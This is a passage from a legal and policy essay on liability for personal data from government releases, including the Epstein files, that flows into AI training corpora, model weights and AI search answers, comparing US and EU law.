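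European Union law offers more protection to the person exposed. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), anyone harmed by a violation can claim compensation, including for distress, without proving intent. In a 2023 case about a hacked Bulgarian tax agency, the EU Court of Justice ruled that fear of future misuse can count as damage and that the agency had to prove its security was adequate. But the person still has to prove the harm, and member states may exempt their public bodies from fines.

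### Whoever compiled the corpus

In the United States, the compiler of a training corpus usually owes very little to the people in it. About twenty states have general privacy laws, but these typically exclude information from government records. The California Consumer Privacy Act, for example, excludes information "lawfully made available" from such records, so a company can freely collect an address from a properly published court file.

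The word "lawfully" may matter a great deal for the Epstein survivors. If the department broke the law by publishing a name, a company can't easily claim that the name came from a lawful release. But the statute also excludes truthful, lawfully obtained information on a matter of public concern, and a company might argue that this exclusion covers the files in general.

Winning that argument would give a survivor few direct rights. California lets people sue under the Act only over certain data breaches and leaves other violations to the attorney general and a state privacy agency. The Act's right to deletion covers information that a business collected from the person, so it does not clearly cover a page that a crawler found elsewhere. The Act also cannot be the basis for a private lawsuit under another law. This is an obstacle for the survivors' unfair competition claim, which relies partly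 on the Act.

The Act also applies only to for-profit businesses that meet one of three tests, such as annual revenue above $26.6 million. Common Crawl is a non-profit, and academic researchers compiled CommonPool. Whether such laws cover them matters because Hong and colleagues found identity documents in CommonPool.

In their legal analysis, Hong and colleagues argue that privacy law relies too heavily on the idea of "publicly available" information. A person who posted a résumé for employers, or who had no say in a document's release, has not thereby agreed to its use in training. Hong and colleagues want the law to treat public information differently, with real limits on indiscriminate scraping. The exemption for public information also doesn't account for how often a corpus repeats a name, which strongly affects whether a model memorizes it.

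EU data protection law has no general exemption for public information. In 2008 the Court of Justice ruled that the law applied to a Finnish company that collected tax data the authorities had already made public, republished it and offered it by text message. A company that scrapes a government website in the EU therefore needs a legal basis for using personal data. It must also respect people's right to object, and must normally inform them that it is using their data unless that would take disproportionate effort. Regulators can fine violators up to €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but fines can be hard to collect from a company with no office in Europe. Several regulators have fined Clearview AI, a US company that scraped photographs of faces, and the company has disputed their authority over it.

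### When is a nameless file personal data?

These European duties apply only to personal data. Under the GDPR, a file without names still counts as personal data if anyone could identify a person from it by means "reasonably likely to be used", given the cost, the time needed and the available technology. In September 2025 the Court of Justice clarified this test in a case between the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees EU institutions, and the Single Resolution Board, which deals with failing banks.

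The Board had asked the shareholders and creditors of a failed Spanish bank for comments. It passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names, and kept the key. The Court held that a personal opinion relates to the person who wrote it. It also held that coded data are not always personal data for everyone, because a recipient may have no realistic way to identify anybody. But the Board could use the key to identify the commenters, and its duty to tell them who would receive their comments depended on its own position, so the duty applied even though Deloitte saw only codes.

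Under the ruling, a hospital file with the names removed is still personal data for the agency that keeps the names. Whether it is personal data for a company whose crawler copies it depends on whether that company, or others to whom it makes the data available, could realistically identify the people in it. AI agents make this harder to settle in the company's favour because they make identifying people easier. As identification gets easier, more files become personal data for more holders without any change in the law.

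In November 2025, the European Commission proposed writing its own version of the test into the GDPR, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Information would not be personal data for an organisation that could not itself identify the person by means it was reasonably likely to use, even if a later recipient could identify them. The Commission presented this as a clarification of the Court's rulings that would make the law easier to follow. That is a fair argument in the case of a research group that receives coded records and has neither the key nor any interest in learning names.

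In February 2026, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, and the Supervisor urged lawmakers to reject the change. They argued that it went beyond the Court's rulings and would narrow people's protection. Suppose a crawler copies a benefits file with no names in it, a developer trains a model on the file, and a customer's AI agent later matches a row to a neighbour. Under the proposal, the crawler's operator and the developer could each say that they had been unable to identify anyone. Only the customer would clearly have handled personal data. The change will take effect only if the European Parliament and the member states' governments agree to it.

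### The company that developed the model

A developer that trains on a released record may be able to deny that its model contains the record. In Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024 at the request of Ireland's regulator, the European Data Protection Board said that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data about people in the training corpus directly from the model, or obtain such data through queries, deliberately or by accident. Regulators must decide case by case, considering all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

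The Board set no numerical threshold for insignificant risk, which leaves much undecided because the risk varies widely within one corpus. A regulator might call the risk insignificant for an email address that appeared once, but would struggle to say the same of the often-repeated addresses that Makhlouf and colleagues extracted. The test concerns the individuals in the data, so a low average risk across the corpus should not be enough to pass it.

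Hamburg's data protection authority had taken the opposite view in a discussion paper in July 2024. It argued that a language model stores fragments of words and numerical relations between them, and that neither contains information about an identifiable person. On this view, storing a model is not processing personal data, and a person has no right to have anything erased from the weights. The company that runs a chatbot still processes personal data when a name appears in a question or an answer, so people can demand corrections to that data. Illegal training does not by itself make it illegal to use the model.

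The extraction experiments are evidence against Hamburg's description and support the U.S. Copyright Office's view that text a model can reproduce must exist in some form in its weights. Courts have reached different answers to a related copyright question. In November 2025 a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics they could reproduce, while the High Court in London held that an image model that did not store its training pictures was not an infringing copy.

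Hamburg has a better argument about remedies. Unlearning methods damage a model's knowledge of other people and may not remove the targeted fact, so a right to have the weights corrected could require retraining the model. Blocking an answer is much cheaper, but it protects nobody once a company has published the weights.

The Board's approach gives regulators more power. They can order a developer to delete an unlawful dataset or, if milder measures are not enough, the model itself. The Board also expects a company that uses another developer's model to reasonably check whether the developer trained it lawfully. If the model really is anonymous, earlier violations do not affect whether its later use is lawful.

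In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices, and it has sometimes required companies to delete models they built from improperly obtained data. In a 2021 settlement, a photo app had to delete facial recognition algorithms it had developed with users' pictures. Individuals can't bring cases under the law that gives the commission this power. California moved closer to the European Board's position by amending its privacy act to state that personal information can exist in an AI system capable of outputting it, but the act's exemption for government records still applies.

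A person who does sue a developer will have trouble proving that the model memorized her address, since the model could also have produced it by a lucky guess or a search. If the address was memorized, she must show which copy the developer trained on, and tests for whether a passage was in a corpus perform little better than chance. The developer could check its training data, but in a US court she would normally get access to that evidence only in discovery. A judge may postpone discovery until the claims survive a motion to dismiss, as one did in the case against Google and xAI.

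### The company that shows the answer

The survivors have sued Google and xAI under ordinary state law. For one claim, public disclosure of private facts, they must show that a defendant publicised private information, that a reasonable person would find the disclosure highly offensive, and that the public had no legitimate interest in the information. They also claim negligence, negligent infliction of emotional distress and unfair competition. They want damages and a court order to remove their details.

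The obvious defence for a company in this position is Section 230 of the 1996 Communications Decency Act, which bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of "information provided by another information content provider". A search engine is therefore generally not liable for linking to a harmful page, even after the victim complains. But Section 230 does not cover content that the service helped to create. The federal appeals court for the western states has held that a website loses the protection when it contributes materially to what makes the content illegal.

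Google could argue that the names and addresses came from the Justice Department and from websites that copied its files, and that AI Mode only found and rearranged them. On this argument, the harmful part of the answer is the address, which Google did not supply. The survivors reply that AI Mode "is not a neutral search index". AI Mode alone wrote the sentence that joined a woman's name, her email address and the Epstein files, and it turned the address into a link. Senator Ron Wyden, who helped write Section 230, has said that it does not cover AI chatbots, according to Gizmodo's *Epstein Victims Sue Google, Claim AI Mode Exposed Personal Information*, but a legislator's later opinion does not bind a court.

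Both arguments have merit, and the result may depend on what the judge considers unlawful. Google's position is strong if the unlawful act is disclosing the address, because the address came from elsewhere, but weaker if it is combining the facts into an answer that invites contact, because Google's own system did that. The developer of a model that answers from memory would probably find it harder to claim this protection, because the model shows no outside page as the source and may have altered the facts.

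No ruling has settled the question. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that in July a Delaware judge let an activist sue Google over false accusations allegedly made by its earlier chatbot, Bard. The judge relied on ordinary defamation rules and left the new issues for later. That case concerns invented claims, which may have no other author. The survivors complain about true facts, so Section 230 is a greater obstacle for them.

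A recent decision in a different dispute could still affect the survivors' case. In August, Judge Nguyen (2026), in *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, wrote for the appeals court that covers California that Meta could not immediately appeal a trial judge's refusal to grant it Section 230 protection on several claims. EPIC (2026), the privacy group, points out that the court avoided deciding whether the protection applied. If the judge in the survivors' case refuses Google immunity, Google will probably have to go through discovery, which companies try hard to avoid, and hand over internal documents before it can appeal.

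The companies may also have a free speech defence. In *Florida Star*, a 1989 case, a sheriff's department mistakenly left a rape victim's full name in a report in its press room, and a newspaper printed it. A state law forbade publishing the name, and a jury awarded the victim damages. The Supreme Court overturned the award because the newspaper had lawfully obtained truthful information about a matter of public significance, and the government could have protected the victim by controlling its own records. The survivors' case closely resembles this one, but the newspaper printed the name once, whereas Google allegedly kept displaying details after warnings. A survivor's email address also adds little to public understanding of Epstein's crimes.

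The plaintiffs also allege that ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity gave no information about victims in similar repeated tests. If this is accurate, it suggests that an AI company can avoid such answers without shutting down its product. But these were the plaintiffs' own tests, and the tools may differ in which pages they can search and in how strictly they filter.

In the EU, a person can ask a search engine to remove links about them from results for their name, under a 2014 ruling by the Court of Justice. The company must weigh the request against the public's interest in the information, and if it refuses, the person can complain to a regulator or go to court. The ruling predates AI-written answers, but a company that decides how personal data appear in such an answer should find it hard to argue that it has fewer duties than one that shows a link.

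### The person who makes the match

Someone who re-identifies a record often bears the most moral blame but faces the least practical risk. The United States has no general federal crime of re-identification. California forbids re-identifying certain patient data, and an agency can sue someone who breaks the terms of a data agreement. The victim can sue for disclosure of private facts if the person publicises what they found, but that claim may fail for lack of publicity if the person uses it privately, such as to refuse someone a job or follow an ex-partner.

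California also lets victims sue over doxxing, which means disclosing personal details with intent to put someone in fear or provoke harassment. In their original complaint against Google, the survivors said they would add this claim only if discovery produced evidence of intent. That restraint is sensible, because a company that ignores a removal request may be reckless without wanting anyone to be harassed.

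Under European law, which is broader, anyone who links a nameless record to a person is processing personal data and normally needs a legal basis, unless the activity is purely personal or household. That exception doesn't cover posting the result online. The UK also makes some re-identification a crime, but victims can't use any of these rules against someone who can't be found.

### Where should responsibility lie?

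Culnane and colleagues, who found the flaw in Australia's medical billing data, argue for placing responsibility on the agency. Only the agency sees the file before publication, and a mistake it prevents never reaches a crawler, a model or a stalker. The Supreme Court's reasoning in *Florida Star* also supports this view. The best objection is that heavy liability would lead officials to release less. Some of the women harmed by the Epstein release had demanded it, and an agency that feared paying for every missed name might have fought the release or taken years to complete it. Making agencies pay only for careless errors, up to a limit, would reduce that danger but leave badly hurt people without full compensation.

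The survivors' lawyers argue that the company displaying the details is also responsible. A victim can identify the page and the company can block it, without anyone having to predict what an unknown attacker will do. In Courthouse News' *Epstein sexual assault survivors file class action*, one of the lawyers, Elizabeth Kramer, calls Google's refusal a source of "renewed victimization". But the files also name wealthy and powerful people who want to disappear from search results. A company that risks damages for every refusal will tend to grant bad requests along with good ones, and the public won't know what it removed. Limiting the duty to block to contact details and the identities of crime victims would answer much of this objection, because reporting on the powerful requires neither.

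Hong and colleagues would intervene earlier, when the data is collected. One corpus can feed many models, so a single deletion by its compiler may do more than complaints to each developer. But the compilers who publish their corpora are often non-profits and academics, and researchers can measure memorization only because public corpora exist. A rule that frightened these compilers into secrecy would leave commercial corpora just as large and much harder to inspect. Liability should therefore depend on what a compiler does to find and remove personal data, and should not favor compilers who hide their collections.

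The European Data Protection Board and Hamburg disagree partly over whether to hold developers accountable for what their models retain, as the Board would, or to concentrate on the answers people see, as Hamburg would. The Board's position makes more sense for models with published weights, because no one can rely on the companies that later run them to block leaks. For a model that stays on its developer's servers, a working block would protect most people about as well as an uncertain attempt at unlearning.

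Australia's former government wanted to punish people who re-identify individuals in released data, arguing that publishing useful data is legitimate and attacking it is not. This argument is strongest when an attacker works hard to defeat careful protection. It doesn't apply to the Epstein files, because the names were already in the text and AI Mode didn't have to re-identify anyone.

Responsibility is hardest to assign when no one has obviously done wrong. Suppose an agency removes the names from a health survey and publishes it after it passes every current privacy test. Three years later an employer's AI agent, asked for an ordinary analysis, uses an employee's web page to match her to a row in the survey. The agency was careful, the agent's developer may never have seen the survey, and the employer did not ask for a name. US law might offer her nothing unless the employer used or spread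 the information. A no-fault fund, like the one that compensates Americans injured by vaccines, could pay people like her without proof that anyone was at fault. It would still need proof that the details came from a government release, and if agencies and AI companies paid the same amount into it however careful they were, it would give them no reason to take more care.
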